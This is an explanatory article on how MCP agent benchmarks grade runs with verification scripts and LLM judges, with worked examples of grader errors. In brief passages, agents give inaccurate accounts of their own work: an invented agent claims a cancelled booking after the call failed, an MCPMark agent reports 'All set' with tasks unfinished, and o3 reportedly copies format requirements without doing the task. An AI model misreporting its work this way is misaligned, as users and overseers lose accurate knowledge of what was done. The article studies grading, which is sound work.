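# Grading agent runs in MCP benchmarks: verification scripts and LLM judges

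## What is there to grade when an agent works through MCP servers?

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting applications built on large language models to outside data and software. Anthropic introduced it in late 2024, and it has become a common way to give a model access to services such as GitHub, Notion, databases and maps. In July 2026, the project that maintains the standard reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

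An agent is a language model that uses such services to carry out a task over several steps. To compare agents, researchers build benchmarks, which are sets of tasks. A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from the instruction to the final message, and a grader decides whether the agent did the task. In benchmarks built on MCP, the grader is usually a verification script (a program written for one task that returns pass or fail) or an LLM judge (a language model instructed to score another model's run). What a grader can determine about a run depends on what the run leaves behind, which depends on how MCP divides the work.

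### How an agent acts through MCP

The official overview by Model Context Protocol (2026) distinguishes a host, clients and servers. The host is the application the user interacts with, such as the code editor Visual Studio Code. A server is a program that offers a service's functions and data in the form the standard prescribes. The host creates a separate client for each server to maintain the connection. For example, Visual Studio Code creates one client when it connects to the server of Sentry, an error-monitoring service, and another when it connects to a server for local files. A server may run on the user's own machine or on a company's computers.

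Servers can offer several things, but benchmarks mostly concern tools, which are functions a model can call, such as a database query or a file edit. The client first asks the server for a list of tools, and the server returns each tool's name, description and inputs. The application shows this list to the model. When the model picks a tool, the application sends the request to the right server and passes the result back to the model. In an example from Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a weather tool receives the location "New York" and returns a line of text with the temperature and cloud cover. Failed calls also return text, with an error flag, so that the model can correct itself. In one sample error message, the model learns that a departure date must be in the future.

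An agent repeats this exchange many times. *MCPMark* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a deliberately simple loop in which the model calls tools, reads the results and chooses its next step until it writes a message with no tool call. Each run is limited to 100 turns or one hour. Models averaged 16.2 turns and 17.4 tool calls per task, so many steps can go wrong well before the final message.

### Final state, final answer and trace

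Three kinds of evidence remain after a run. The final state is the condition of the files, pages, records or repositories once the agent has stopped. The final answer is the agent's last message to the user. The trace is the full record of the run's messages, tool calls and tool results.

In the design described in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host keeps the full conversation and a server receives only the information it needs, so the trace is on the application's side and the state is on the service's side. For instance, a shopping-cart server stores the contents of each basket under an identifier, which the model must send back with every later call. The July 2026 version of MCP made the protocol stateless, meaning that each request is self-contained, but the services behind it still keep their records.

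The evidence can conflict. In an invented example, a user asks an agent to cancel her hotel booking for 12 June and tell her the refund. The agent calls a search tool, which returns two bookings, one for 12 June and one for 21 June, each with its refund. It then calls the cancellation tool with a mistyped booking number, and the server returns an error. The agent still tells her that it has cancelled the booking and that she will get 180 euros back.

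Here the final answer reports success, the booking still stands in the hotel's database, and the trace contains the error. A grader that reads only the final answer will probably pass the run, while one that looks up the booking will fail it. A grader with the trace can fail the run if it notices the error and doesn't simply trust the final answer. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* similarly distinguishes an agent's statement that it has booked a flight from the outcome, which is whether the reservation exists in the database.

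The final state is good evidence about the changes a grader thinks to look for, but checking it can miss other errors. If the agent cancels the right booking but wrongly reports a refund of 108 euros, the state is correct and the user has still received a wrong answer. If the agent cancels both bookings, a script that checks only whether the 12 June booking is gone will still pass the run.

The trace records what a tool returned, not what the service did, so it can show a success message for a change that the service never stored. WebArena, a benchmark for web-browsing agents that does not use MCP, guards against a similar problem. Anthropic notes that it checks the shop's records for an order, because a confirmation page alone does not prove that the order exists. Some traces are also incomplete by design. The agent loop in *MCP-Bench* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) records a summary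 of each tool's output instead of the output itself, because some tools return very long texts.

### Changing something and looking something up

The booking task asks for a change. Many tasks ask only for information, and these leave a grader with less to inspect.

An MCP server can label this difference for each tool, by marking the tool as read-only or its changes as destructive. Model Context Protocol (2026) explains that these labels are hints, and that a client must not rely on them unless it trusts the server. An unmarked tool is treated as one that may change things. To find out whether a task alters anything, a benchmark builder therefore has to check the task and the server's behaviour as well as the labels.

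Many tasks in MCPMark require the agent to change something, for example by updating properties in Notion, managing pull requests on GitHub or reorganising folders. MCP-Bench has typical lookup tasks. One is to plan a week of hiking and camping that starts and ends in Denver, with drive times, weather and campsites. Another is to find evidence on why melanoma patients with a particular mutation become resistant to treatment, with paper identifiers and trial numbers. A perfect run on either task leaves the map service and the medical databases unchanged, so the final state is the same as after a run that did nothing.

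For a pure lookup, the evidence consists of the answer and the trace. The trace matters because a model asked for drive times, for example, can write plausible ones from memory, and some may be right, so the answer alone doesn't show whether the agent consulted a map.

Some tasks combine a lookup with a small change. *LiveMCP-101* (Yin, Shen and colleagues, 2025), for example, asks an agent to find the five most recently opened unresolved issues in a GitHub repository and save their titles and links in a file. A script can open the file, but checking it still requires a list of the five issues that were correct at the time of the run.

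Most of a benchmark's tasks can be lookups. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) automatically generated the tasks in *DynamicMCPBench* from 121 live servers, and 88% of the tasks read live data while 12% changed a server's state. The proportion will differ in other benchmarks, but a grading method that inspects changed state would have had little to inspect for most of these tasks.

### Why real servers make grading hard

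A stored answer to a question about a share price may be wrong by the next morning. Any benchmark on live services faces this problem, and benchmarks handle it differently. *MCP-Universe* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses 84 checking programs, 48 of which fetch the current correct answer when they grade. *LiveMCP-101* has a reference agent carry out a known plan at the same time as the agent under test. *MCP-AgentBench* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) stores the answer that was correct when the task was prepared, which is simpler, but the answer can go out of date.

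Reference answers can be poor even before they go out of date. Human reviewers checked 750 DynamicMCPBench results and judged 99% of the questions valid but only 79% of the reference answers fully correct. A grader that compared answers would have penalised a good run on roughly one task in five. The reviewers agreed less about the answers than about the questions, so the 79% figure is somewhat uncertain.

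An agent can also do most tasks in more than one way. It might find a museum's opening hours through a map service or on the museum's website, and a grader that requires one particular sequence of calls will wrongly reject one of these. Mo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LiveMCPBench*, give this as a reason for using an LLM judge. Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-Atlas*, record one working route for every task, but use it only to check and diagnose tasks, not to decide whether an agent passes.

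Trying to solve the first problem can make the second worse. DynamicMCPBench replays recorded server responses, so every model sees identical data, but an agent gets an error if it makes a sensible call that isn't in the recording. Kamiński and colleagues acknowledge that an entirely new route therefore fails, even if it would have worked on the live server.

When a task changes something, the benchmark has to undo the change before the next run. If one agent cancels a booking, for example, the booking must be restored before another agent can attempt the same task. MCPMark restores each environment to its initial state after grading. This is fairly easy for a folder of files and much harder for an online account. In *The Tool Decathlon* (Toolathlon), Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) give the example of a Gmail inbox with hundreds of messages from different people. A realistic version would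 require hundreds of Google accounts for every user of the benchmark, plus a reset before each run. For many tasks, they instead host open-source email, course-management and shop software on local machines. MCP-AgentBench avoids the issue by leaving out servers that keep state between queries. This makes results easier to reproduce but excludes most of what could go wrong in the booking example.

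### Wrong verdicts and repeated attempts

A grader can make two kinds of error. A false acceptance is when it passes a run that did not do the task, such as the one where the agent never cancelled the booking. A false rejection is when it fails a run that did the task, for example because the agent found the booking through an unexpected tool.

The two errors can offset each other in an overall score. If 40 of 100 runs did the task, a grader that rejects 20% of good runs and accepts 5% of bad ones passes 32 good runs and 3 bad ones. The score is 35%, close to the true 40%, although 11 verdicts are wrong. If a weak agent has only 5 good runs in 100, the same grader passes 4 good runs and about 5 bad ones, so the score is nearly double the true rate and more than half of the passes are false. A small rate of false acceptance therefore matters most when few runs succeed.

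An agent's results also vary from one attempt to the next, so benchmarks often run each task several times. Pass@1 is the share of tasks an agent solves in one attempt, usually averaged over several attempts. Pass^k is the share it solves in all *k* attempts. MCPMark also reports pass@4, the share solved at least once in four attempts.

Suppose an agent tries four tasks four times each. It solves one task every time, another three times, another once and the last one never. That is 8 successes in 16 attempts, so pass@1 is 50%. It solves only one of the four tasks on every attempt, so pass^4 is 25%. It solves three of the four at least once, so pass@4 is 75%.

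In the 2025 MCPMark tests, the best model, GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort, had a pass@1 of 52.56%, a pass^4 of 33.86% and a pass@4 of 68.50%. If it had the same 52.56% chance of success on every task, independently on each run, its pass^4 would have been 0.5256⁴, or about 8%. The much higher actual pass^4 indicates that the model solved some tasks reliably and others hardly ever.

Random grading errors lower pass^4 more than pass@1. If a grader rejects one good run in twenty at random, a flawless agent gets a pass@1 of 95% but a pass^4 of about 81%, because pass^4 requires all four runs to pass. A faulty script is more likely to reject the same correct solution every time, which lowers both measures by the same amount. Repeating the runs will not reveal this fault.

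### Eight benchmarks compared

The main MCP benchmarks differ as much in the evidence they use as in whether a script or an LLM judge does the grading. Scripts inspect the state of a service or an answer with a checkable form. LLM judges read text that the agent or its tools produced, so they usually have only indirect evidence of a service's state.

| Benchmark | Described by | Servers | Tasks | What the grader reads | Who gives the verdict |
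|---|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| MCPMark | Wu and colleagues | 5 | 127 | Final state | Verification script |
| MCP-Universe | Luo and colleagues | 11 | 231 | Final answer or final state, depending on the task | Verification script |
| Toolathlon | Li and colleagues | 32 | 108 | Final state | Verification script |
| MCP-Bench | Wang and colleagues | 28 | 104 | Trace and final answer | Rule-based checks of the tool calls, and an LLM judge |
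| LiveMCPBench | Mo and colleagues | 70 | 95 | Trace, with a list of key points for the task | LLM judge |
| LiveMCP-101 | Yin and colleagues | 41 | 101 | Final result and trace, against a simultaneous reference run | LLM judge |
| MCP-AgentBench | Guo and colleagues | 33 | 600 | Final answer, against a stored reference answer | LLM judge |
| MCP-Atlas | Bandi and colleagues | 36 | 1,000 | Final answer, against a list of facts it must contain | LLM judge, fact by fact |

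## How does a verification script grade a run?

A verification script compares what an agent left behind with what the task required. Someone has to decide in advance which facts about the result matter and write a check for each. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with an MCPMark task in which an agent updates an online résumé in Notion. The agent has to delete an outdated project, add a new one, put a divider, a heading and a paragraph after it, and add a section with at least three skills below "Interest".

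In the example run from MCPMark, the agent's final message begins "All set" and lists the changes it made. The script then checks the page itself. The old project is gone, the new one is there and the skills section is in the right place, but the extra blocks are missing and the section has only one skill. MCPMark passes a run only if every check succeeds, so this run fails despite meeting three of the five requirements. The one skill the agent added was "Vibe Coding", and two more like it would have satisfied the skills check, which apparently counts skills without testing whether they are suitable for a résumé.

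### From initial state to reset

Of MCPMark's 127 tasks, 30 involve local files, 28 Notion, 25 Playwright (browser-control software), 23 GitHub and 21 the PostgreSQL database. Each task has an instruction and its own verification script. The instructions average 288.6 words, and the scripts average 209.8 lines of code.

The tasks use 38 initial states, or about three tasks per state. Wu and colleagues wanted the states to resemble real use. The Notion pages come from public templates, such as a planner for a trip to Japan, most of the GitHub repositories are real software projects, and the databases are public samples. Some of the folders come from the researchers' own computers, and language models generated the contents of others.

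Every run follows the same four steps:

1. The benchmark sets up the task's initial state.
2. The agent works until it sends a final message or reaches a limit.
3. The script examines the final state and returns pass or fail.
4. The benchmark restores the initial state for the next run.

The fixed starting point makes a script much easier to write. If a folder always contains the same files, the task's author can work out the correct contents of a new spreadsheet once and store them in the script. The author also knows what was on a page before the run and can tell the agent's changes from the original content.

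The agent's route to the final state doesn't affect the verdict, so a benchmark can test one model with different MCP servers for the same service. A grader that compared tool calls with a stored sequence would need a new sequence for every server whose tools differed. In a comparison by Wu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4's pass@1 on the GitHub tasks was 16.3% with GitHub's official server and 31.5% with one from KlavisAI.

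Most failures would also be hard to notice without examining the result. For GPT-5 at high reasoning effort and for Kimi K2, more than 80% of failed runs ended normally. The agent did not run out of turns, give up or send malformed calls, but its result did not meet the requirements. These figures depend on the scripts being right, because a correct run that a script rejected would be counted in the same category.

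### How people and agents write a script

A human expert creates each MCPMark task with two agents, one that proposes tasks and one that carries them out. The expert and the first agent explore an initial state together. The agent then proposes a task, or makes an existing one harder, for example by removing unnecessary instructions or adding longer documents to read. The expert makes sure that the task remains practical and that a program can check it.

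Next, the agent drafts the verification script. The expert completes the task with help from the second agent, runs the script on the result, and revises the script until it matches the instruction. The expert then alters the final state by hand and runs the script again to check whether it still distinguishes success from failure. The whole process takes three to five hours per task.

The last step matters because testing a script on a correct result shows only whether it wrongly rejects correct work. A script that accepts the result may still accept everything, so the expert also needs to test it on wrong results. The most useful are near-misses, which are wrong in one small respect, such as a spreadsheet with one wrong digit. An empty folder is a weaker test because almost any script will reject it.

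Under the guideline for browser tasks, experts should "stress-test the checker" on correct and incorrect outcomes, including edge cases. How well this works depends on which mistakes the experts think of. Wu and colleagues do not report how many altered states they tried for each script or how many faults they found this way.

After this, other experts reviewed every task, and a wider community checked the tasks for a month. The team also re-examined every task that no model had solved. This is sensible because a task can score zero either because it is very hard or because its script rejects correct work. But it doesn't help find scripts that are too lenient, since a bad run that passes looks like an ordinary success and nobody has a reason to recheck it.

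The need for a script also affects which tasks enter the benchmark. The instructions for the task-creating agent tell it to avoid open-ended outcomes, and the guideline suggests that experts send a task back if it is "not sufficiently verifiable". MCPMark's results therefore concern tasks whose outcomes can be specified in code.

### A worked example

One of MCPMark's file tasks asks an agent to extract contact details from documents in various formats, put them in a CSV file (a plain-text table) and analyse them. Wu and colleagues list five checks for this task: the CSV file exists, a text file with the answer exists, both are in the right place, the CSV has the correct structure, and the answer is correct. Claude Sonnet 4 passed all five in the run they show. Gemini 2.5 Pro created both files but failed because their contents were wrong.

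The sketch below is based on the names of those checks, but the details are invented, and the real script may check more under each name. Suppose the instruction asks for the names, email addresses and phone numbers of the 12 people mentioned in the documents, and for the occupation of one of them, Maria Lopez, who is a dentist.

```
verify(desktop):
    csv = find_file("contacts.csv")
    txt = find_file("answer.txt")

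    if csv is missing:                               return FAIL  # check 1
    if txt is missing:                               return FAIL  # check 2
    if csv or txt is outside the desktop folder:     return FAIL  # check 3

    table = read(csv)
    if table.columns != ["name", "email", "phone"]:  return FAIL  # check 4
    if table.number_of_rows != 12:                   return FAIL  # check 4

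    if "dentist" not in lowercase(read(txt)):        return FAIL  # check 5
    return PASS
```

This script allows some variation in correct work, but it also makes both kinds of error:

| What the agent produced | Is it right? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The 12 contacts in an unexpected order | Yes | Pass |
| "Maria Lopez is a dentist" instead of "Dentist" | Yes | Pass |
| "Dental surgeon" | Yes | Fail |
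| Columns headed "Name", "Email" and "Phone" | Depends on the instruction | Fail |
| One phone number with a wrong digit | No | Pass |
| "Either a dentist or a teacher" | No | Pass |
| Two correct files, but the agent deleted the original documents | No | Pass |

The script never checks the phone numbers, which an expert could discover by changing one digit in the table and running the script again. Comparing every row with a stored list of contacts would fix this, but the script would need to remove spaces and punctuation first, or it would reject "555 0100" if the list had "555-0100". Requiring the text file to contain only the word "dentist" would exclude the answer that names two occupations, but it would also exclude a correct answer written as a full sentence.

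The task author can often avoid this trade-off by changing the instruction. If it requires the agent to write a single word or use specific column headings, a strict comparison becomes fair. This is probably one reason MCPMark's instructions are so long.

The deleted documents are easier to detect. The author knows what the folder contained at the start, so the script can check that every original file is still there and unchanged. Someone has to think to add this check, though, because the instruction is unlikely to include a rule against deleting files.

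### Services keep different records

A final state sometimes includes evidence of how the agent reached it. In one of MCPMark's GitHub tasks, the agent has to set up ESLint, a program that finds problems in JavaScript code, to run automatically on every proposed change. The script checks for a branch, two configuration files, a pull request, a fix to the errors, and one failed and one successful automated run. Because GitHub keeps a record of automated runs, the script can confirm that ESLint caught the errors before the agent fixed them.

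Ordinary folders have no comparable history, so a script for the contacts task can't use the folder to check whether the agent read all the documents or stopped once it had found 12 people.

A login leaves even less to inspect, because it creates no file or record. One browser task involves signing in to a test page and passing Cloudflare Turnstile, a challenge meant to keep out automated visitors. According to the task sheet in Wu and colleagues' 2025 preprint, the page displays a success message without moving to a new page, and the agent has to repeat that message in its output. The two checks are whether the credentials were correct and whether the agent passed the challenge. The message gives the grader something to read, but it comes from the agent rather than from a service.

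### Evaluators in MCP-Universe

MCPMark has a separate script for each task. MCP-Universe, by Luo and colleagues, instead has 84 evaluators, which are smaller checking functions that different tasks can combine and reuse. Its 231 tasks supply the details, such as the names of the branches that a repository should contain. The evaluators fall into three groups:

- Four format evaluators check whether the agent's answer has the required form.
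- Thirty-two static evaluators check results that do not change over time, such as the number of goals a footballer scored in a past season. The researchers looked up the correct answers by hand.
- Forty-eight dynamic evaluators obtain the correct answer when they grade. Examples include the price of a future flight, the weather in a particular place and the number of open issues in a GitHub repository.

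A format evaluator can falsely reject a correct answer that the agent presents badly. This risk is substantial for some models, since Gemini 2.5 Flash passed only 51% of the format checks, while Claude Sonnet 4 passed 98%. Passing a format check is also weak evidence that the agent did the work. Luo and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 sometimes copied the format requirements from the prompt and did nothing else.

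The overall verdict is pass or fail, but the researchers also report the average share of evaluators that each model passed. GPT-5 solved 44% of tasks and passed 60% of evaluators on average. If every solved task counts as 100%, its failed runs passed about 29% of their evaluators on average. Some of that credit may be for correct formatting alone.

Luo and colleagues describe all of these evaluators as execution-based, but this does not mean that they all inspect the state of a service. Three examples of their code show the differences:

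| Check | What it takes from the agent's answer | What it takes from a service |
|---|---|---|
| Do the required branches exist? | Nothing | The list of branches in the GitHub repository |
| Is each stop on a route the right type of place? | The name and identifier of each stop | The types that Google Maps gives for that place |
| Is the profit on an investment correct? | A date and an amount | Share prices from Yahoo Finance |

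Only the branch check examines something the agent was supposed to change. The other two check the agent's answer against correct information from a service. Format evaluators examine only the answer, as do static evaluators that compare it with a stored value.

Luo and colleagues do not say how many evaluators belong in each of these categories, but their example tasks give a rough idea. The examples for GitHub and the 3D design program Blender ask the agent to create or change something, and those two areas have 52 tasks. The examples for maps, finance, web searches and browsing ask for an answer, and those areas have the other 179 tasks (77%). The true split may differ because there are only five examples for each area, but this estimate is consistent with Wu and colleagues' description of MCP-Universe as "read-heavy".

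The code also shows why a task usually needs several evaluators. One example task asks for a repository with three branches, several files with specified contents and a pull request. The branch check would pass if the three branches existed, even if the files and pull request were missing. The check on map stops examines each stop in the agent's list and passes if it finds no fault, so it would pass an empty list, and another evaluator has to count the stops.

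The scripts can also reject correct runs. The branch check lists the branches through the GitHub MCP server, and if the server returns an error, the code reports that the branches don't exist. Unless another part of the system tries again, a temporary GitHub fault would count against the agent. The map check searches for each stop by name and then looks for its identifier in the results. If the search doesn't return that place, the check fails, even if the place exists and is of the right type.

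### How an evaluator fetches an answer

In the investment check, the evaluator works out the correct answer itself. The task's settings contain a company's ticker symbol, a start date, an end date and the sum invested. The evaluator first checks that the agent has supplied a date and a profit, and that the date matches the start date exactly. It then retrieves the share prices, calculates the investment's value on the end date, and subtracts the original sum to get the correct profit. The agent passes if its profit figure is within 0.5 of the correct one.

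Suppose the task is to calculate the profit on 25,000 dollars invested at 100 dollars a share, which buys 250 shares. If the price on the end date is 130.004 dollars, the shares are worth 32,501 dollars and the profit is 7,501 dollars. An agent that answers 7501.30 passes. An agent that uses the right method but rounds the final share price to 130 dollars gets 7,500 dollars and fails, because dropping 0.4 cents a share lowers the total by a dollar.

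An agent that writes "7,501" will also fail if the comma reaches the evaluator, because the function that converts text into a number does not accept commas. Neither rejection is related to the agent's ability to find share prices. Scaling the tolerance with the size of the investment would fix the first problem, and removing commas before the conversion would fix the second.

The prices in this example are historical, so it makes little difference when the evaluator runs, but timing matters more when the answer is changing. In one MCP-Universe task, the agent has to find Google's repositories with "generative-ai" in their names, count the open issues labelled as bugs in each, and save the counts as a CSV file in a new repository. To grade this, an evaluator has to read the agent's file and count the issues again.

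If the agent correctly counts 14 issues at 10:00, someone reports another bug at 10:05, and the evaluator counts 15 at 10:10, an exact comparison will reject the agent's file even though it was correct when written. Fetching a new answer prevents an outdated reference only if little changes between the agent's lookup and the evaluator's. LiveMCP-101 reduces this gap by doing a reference run at the same time as the agent's.

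### Toolathlon's scripts

Toolathlon, by Li and colleagues, uses a separate handwritten script for each of its 108 tasks. Some scripts compare the final state with a stored copy of the correct one. Others, such as those for tasks about Nvidia's shareholders and train timetables, must follow a reference procedure to get current information. About two-thirds of the tasks start from a prepared state, and each task runs in its own container, an isolated software environment, so that parallel runs don't interfere with each other.

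In one task, students have emailed their programming homework, and the agent has to download each file, run it and enter a grade in the course-management system Canvas. A program gets 10 if it works and 0 if it doesn't, and only each student's latest submission counts. A script can compare the grades in Canvas with the correct ones. This can catch an agent that grades an earlier submission, since it may enter the wrong score. However, an agent that only read the programs and guessed correctly which ones work would leave the same grades as one that ran them.

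Toolathlon tells the agent less explicitly than MCPMark what the script will require. Li and colleagues criticise MCPMark's instructions as overly detailed, and write shorter, vaguer ones for Toolathlon because real users rarely specify everything. For example, one instruction asks the agent to update candidates' details in a Notion database from a set of résumés. It doesn't give the format, but the agent can copy the format of existing entries.

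This puts part of the specification in the initial state. The instructions can be vague without making the scripts arbitrary, as long as the existing data allow only one reasonable interpretation, which Li and colleagues require of their tasks. If they misjudge this for a task, the script will reject agents that chose a different but equally sensible format. In MCPMark, the corresponding risk is that a long instruction includes some of the planning the agent would otherwise do.

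Because the scripts check final states, the agent doesn't have to use MCP. Li and colleagues note that an agent could also do the tasks through graphical interfaces or a command line if it had the necessary passwords.

### Do live data rule out an LLM judge?

Luo and colleagues chose evaluators over an LLM judge partly because many of their tasks use live data. An LLM's training data ends at some date, so it doesn't include today's flight prices or a repository's current issue count. They add that judges have style biases and sometimes hallucinate. Although writing evaluators takes much more human work, they consider it "the only way to achieve a fair and comprehensive evaluation".

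The point about outdated knowledge is correct for a judge that receives only the question and the agent's answer. If the agent reports a fare of $412, the judge can assess whether that fare is plausible but not whether it is correct.

However, a judge can also receive the trace. It can then compare the agent's answer with the fare that the booking site returned, without relying on its own knowledge of fares. LiveMCPBench, which Luo and colleagues name as an example of the approach they reject, gives its judge the trace, so their argument about static knowledge has little force against that benchmark.

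The trace can be better evidence than a new lookup. In the bug report example, it would show that GitHub returned 14 issues at 10:00, so a judge could accept an answer that the evaluator would wrongly reject. A judge could also use a saved trace to grade the run again a month later, when an evaluator that fetched the current count would be comparing the answer with the wrong day's count.

But a trace contains only what the agent looked up. Suppose the agent forgets to restrict its search to bugs and reports 40 issues. GitHub did return 40, so the answer matches the trace, and the judge has to detect that the search was wrong. An evaluator that runs its own search will find 15 and reject the answer without identifying the mistake. This independent lookup is therefore the more important advantage of dynamic evaluators, and it would remain even if judges' knowledge were fully up to date.

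A judge can also use the result of an independent lookup. A program could count the issues and pass the number to the judge along with the agent's answer. But someone would have to write that program, which is much of the work of building a dynamic evaluator. If the answer is a number, using a judge would only make the comparison less predictable. A judge could be useful if the answer is in words, because it might recognise that "dental surgeon" and "dentist" mean the same thing.

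Li and colleagues raise a different objection to judges, arguing that fixed rules applied to the final state are far more reliable and reproducible. Scripts that use a stored reference are reproducible, since the same state always gets the same verdict. Scripts that fetch live data are less so, because a verdict can change when the data do. As evidence of reliability, they cite several widely used benchmarks that grade this way. The popularity of these benchmarks shows that researchers accept the method, but it doesn't show how often the scripts are right.

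Giving a judge current information does not remove the other two problems that Luo and colleagues raise. A judge given the correct fare could still misread a long trace or favour a well-written answer. Luo and colleagues report no test of a judge on their own tasks, so we can't tell from their results how often this happens.

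## How does an LLM judge grade a run?

An LLM judge receives a prompt containing material from the run and scoring instructions, whose criteria and scale form the rubric. Unlike a script, the judge decides for itself whether the agent met each requirement and how much a failure matters. The meaning of its score therefore depends on the material in the prompt and the wording of the rubric.

MCP-Bench combines six scores from an LLM judge with three rates that a program calculates. Wang and colleagues describe the full procedure in the 2026 conference version of their paper.

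### What MCP-Bench's judge reads

Each MCP-Bench task has two versions. OpenAI's o4-mini first writes a precise task and a "dependency analysis" of which tool calls need the results of earlier ones. It then rewrites the task as a vague, conversational request with no tool names or steps. In one example from the rewriting instructions, a request to analyse the finances of Apple, Alphabet and Microsoft becomes a remark about rebalancing a portfolio and a question about which company looks strongest.

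The agent sees only the vague version. The judge, which is also o4-mini, sees much more:

- the vague request
- the precise task, which the agent never saw
- the dependency analysis, which the agent never saw either
- the agent's final answer
- the number of rounds the agent took (it can call several tools in one round)
- a summarised trace
- the list of available tools

The hidden material gives the judge requirements to check each run against. A question about which company looks strongest has no obvious requirements, so without the precise task the judge would have to invent them for each run.

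However, the prompt is inconsistent about how to use the precise task. It first allows that the agent may interpret the vague request differently and still be right, but later requires the judge to score task completion and tool selection against the precise task. Suppose the precise task requires debt figures for the last four quarters, while the vague request only mentions worries about debt. An agent that reports only the latest quarter has given a sensible answer, but it has missed three of the four required figures.

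A language model summarises the tool results in the trace, with instructions to keep important findings and numbers. The agent and the judge work from the same summaries, so the judge can't detect a mistake in one of them. If a summary gives the length of a 41-mile trail as 14 miles, the agent will repeat the wrong figure and the judge will find that the trace supports it.

### Six scores from each of five prompts

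The judge gives the run a score from 1 to 10 on each of six sub-dimensions, which belong to three axes:

| Axis | Sub-dimension | What the judge has to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Task completion | Task fulfilment | How many of the requirements the agent met |
| Task completion | Grounding | How many of the answer's claims the tool results support |
| Tool usage | Tool appropriateness | How many of the chosen tools suited their subtask |
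| Tool usage | Parameter accuracy | How many calls had accurate and complete inputs |
| Planning effectiveness | Dependency awareness | How many chains of dependent calls the agent handled correctly |
| Planning effectiveness | Parallelism and efficiency | How many calls were redundant, and how much independent work the agent did in parallel |

Wang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the order of a rubric's parts can affect a judge's scores. MCP-Bench therefore creates five versions of the prompt, which have the same wording but list the axes and sub-dimensions in different random orders. The judge scores the run once with each version, which gives 30 scores. A program averages the two scores on each axis, converts the result to a scale from 0 to 1, and averages across the five versions.

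For example, suppose the judge's five scores are 6, 7, 5, 6 and 6 for dependency awareness and 3, 4, 3, 2 and 3 for parallelism. The averages are 6 and 3, so planning effectiveness is 4.5 out of 10, or 0.45 if the conversion divides by ten.

Averaging reduces random variation and the effect of the order. It doesn't help if the judge makes the same mistake all five times, for example because the summary left out an important result.

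Shuffling the rubric and averaging the resulting scores made the judges agree only slightly more. Wang and colleagues had three models score task completion on 50 tasks, and divided the standard deviation of each task's three scores by their mean. This ratio averaged 16.8% with a single prompt and 15.1% with shuffling and averaging, so most of the disagreement probably had little to do with the order of the rubric.

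### Three rates from the tool calls

The rule-based part of the score uses only the recorded tool calls. A program calculates three rates:

```
valid tool name rate = calls to tools that exist / all calls

schema compliance    = calls to existing tools with correctly formed inputs
                       / calls to existing tools

execution success    = calls that returned a valid result without an error
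                       / all calls
```

A tool's schema specifies which inputs the tool accepts. One MCP-Bench tool, which assesses children's blood pressure, requires an age in whole years from 1 to 17, so a call with the age "seven and a half" would violate its schema.

Suppose an agent makes 20 calls. One names a tool that doesn't exist, two have malformed inputs, and another fails because the service is down. The valid name rate is 19/20 (95%), schema compliance is 17/19 (89.5%) and execution success is 16/20 (80%), for an average of 88.2%. The outage lowers the agent's score even though the agent did nothing wrong in that call.

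None of the three rates measures whether a call was useful. An agent asked about camping near Denver could look up the weather in Paris 20 times and score 100% on all of them. If an agent makes no calls, every denominator is zero, so the rates are undefined.

### The overall score for two models

The overall score is the plain average of four parts: the rule-based part and the judge's three axes. The table below gives the published results for the best and worst of the 20 models. The first row is the average of the three rates, and the next three rows are each the average of two sub-dimensions.

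| Part | GPT-5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Valid tool calls | (1.000 + 0.993 + 0.991) / 3 = 0.995 | (0.961 + 0.894 + 0.909) / 3 = 0.921 |
| Task completion | (0.677 + 0.828) / 2 = 0.753 | (0.261 + 0.295) / 2 = 0.278 |
| Tool usage | (0.767 + 0.749) / 2 = 0.758 | (0.352 + 0.310) / 2 = 0.331 |
| Planning effectiveness | (0.649 + 0.339) / 2 = 0.494 | (0.221 + 0.141) / 2 = 0.181 |
| **Overall (sum divided by 4)** | **0.750** | **0.428** |

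Wang and colleagues report 0.749 for GPT-5, a difference that comes from rounding.

More than half of Llama's score of 0.428 comes from valid tool calls, which contribute 0.921/4, or about 0.23. Task fulfilment, the sub-dimension that most directly measures whether the agent did what the user wanted, has a weight of one-eighth and contributes only 0.033. Llama averaged 156 tool calls per task, and about 91% of them ran successfully. This earned it high marks on the rule-based part, although the judge found that it met few of the requirements.

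Llama's overall score of 0.428 therefore doesn't mean that it solved 43% of the tasks, or that it typically got 43% of the way through one. The judge's six scores average 0.263 for Llama and 0.668 for GPT-5. GPT-5's average is 2.5 times Llama's, while its overall score is 1.75 times Llama's.

The rule-based part hardly distinguishes between models, since it ranges only from 0.918 to 0.995 and adds between 0.23 and 0.25 to every model's overall score. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that strong models have almost reached the maximum, and describe the rule-based rates mainly as sanity checks. They also tried other weightings and found that the rankings stayed essentially the same. Their published figures support this, because removing the rule-based part swaps only two pairs of neighbouring models. The overall score is adequate for ranking models, but task fulfilment is a better guide to how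 much of a task a model can do.

### Gaps and contradictions in the rubric

Even the task fulfilment score is hard to read as a percentage, because MCP-Bench's prompt contains two different scales. The first sets out these bands:

- 1–3 if the agent perfectly completes 10–30% of the requirements
- 4–6 for 40–60%
- 7–8 for 70–80%
- 9–10 for 90–100%

The first scale has no band for results below 10%, or between 30% and 40%, 60% and 70%, or 80% and 90%. The second scale uses the defect rate, which is the share of requirements the agent did not meet. It covers every percentage, but its bands overlap, and it allows a score of 0 even though scores are supposed to run from 1 to 10.

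| Requirements met | Score on the first scale | Score on the second scale |
|---:|---|---|
| 1 of 20 (5%) | No band | 0–3 |
| 7 of 20 (35%) | No band | 3–5 |
| 10 of 20 (50%) | 4–6 | 3–5 or 5–7 |
| 13 of 20 (65%) | No band | 5–7 |
| 16 of 20 (80%) | 7–8 | 7–9 |
| 17 of 20 (85%) | No band | 7–9 |
| 19 of 20 (95%) | 9–10 | 9–10 |

The worked examples in the prompt don't resolve this. One passage gives a 20% defect rate a score of 7, and another gives the same rate an 8.

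The bands for parallelism and efficiency leave another gap. A score of 7–8 requires 20–30% redundant calls and 70–80% of the parallelisable work done in parallel. A score of 9–10 requires fewer than 10% redundant calls and at least 90% done in parallel. An agent that makes no redundant calls and does 75% of the parallelisable work in parallel fits neither band.

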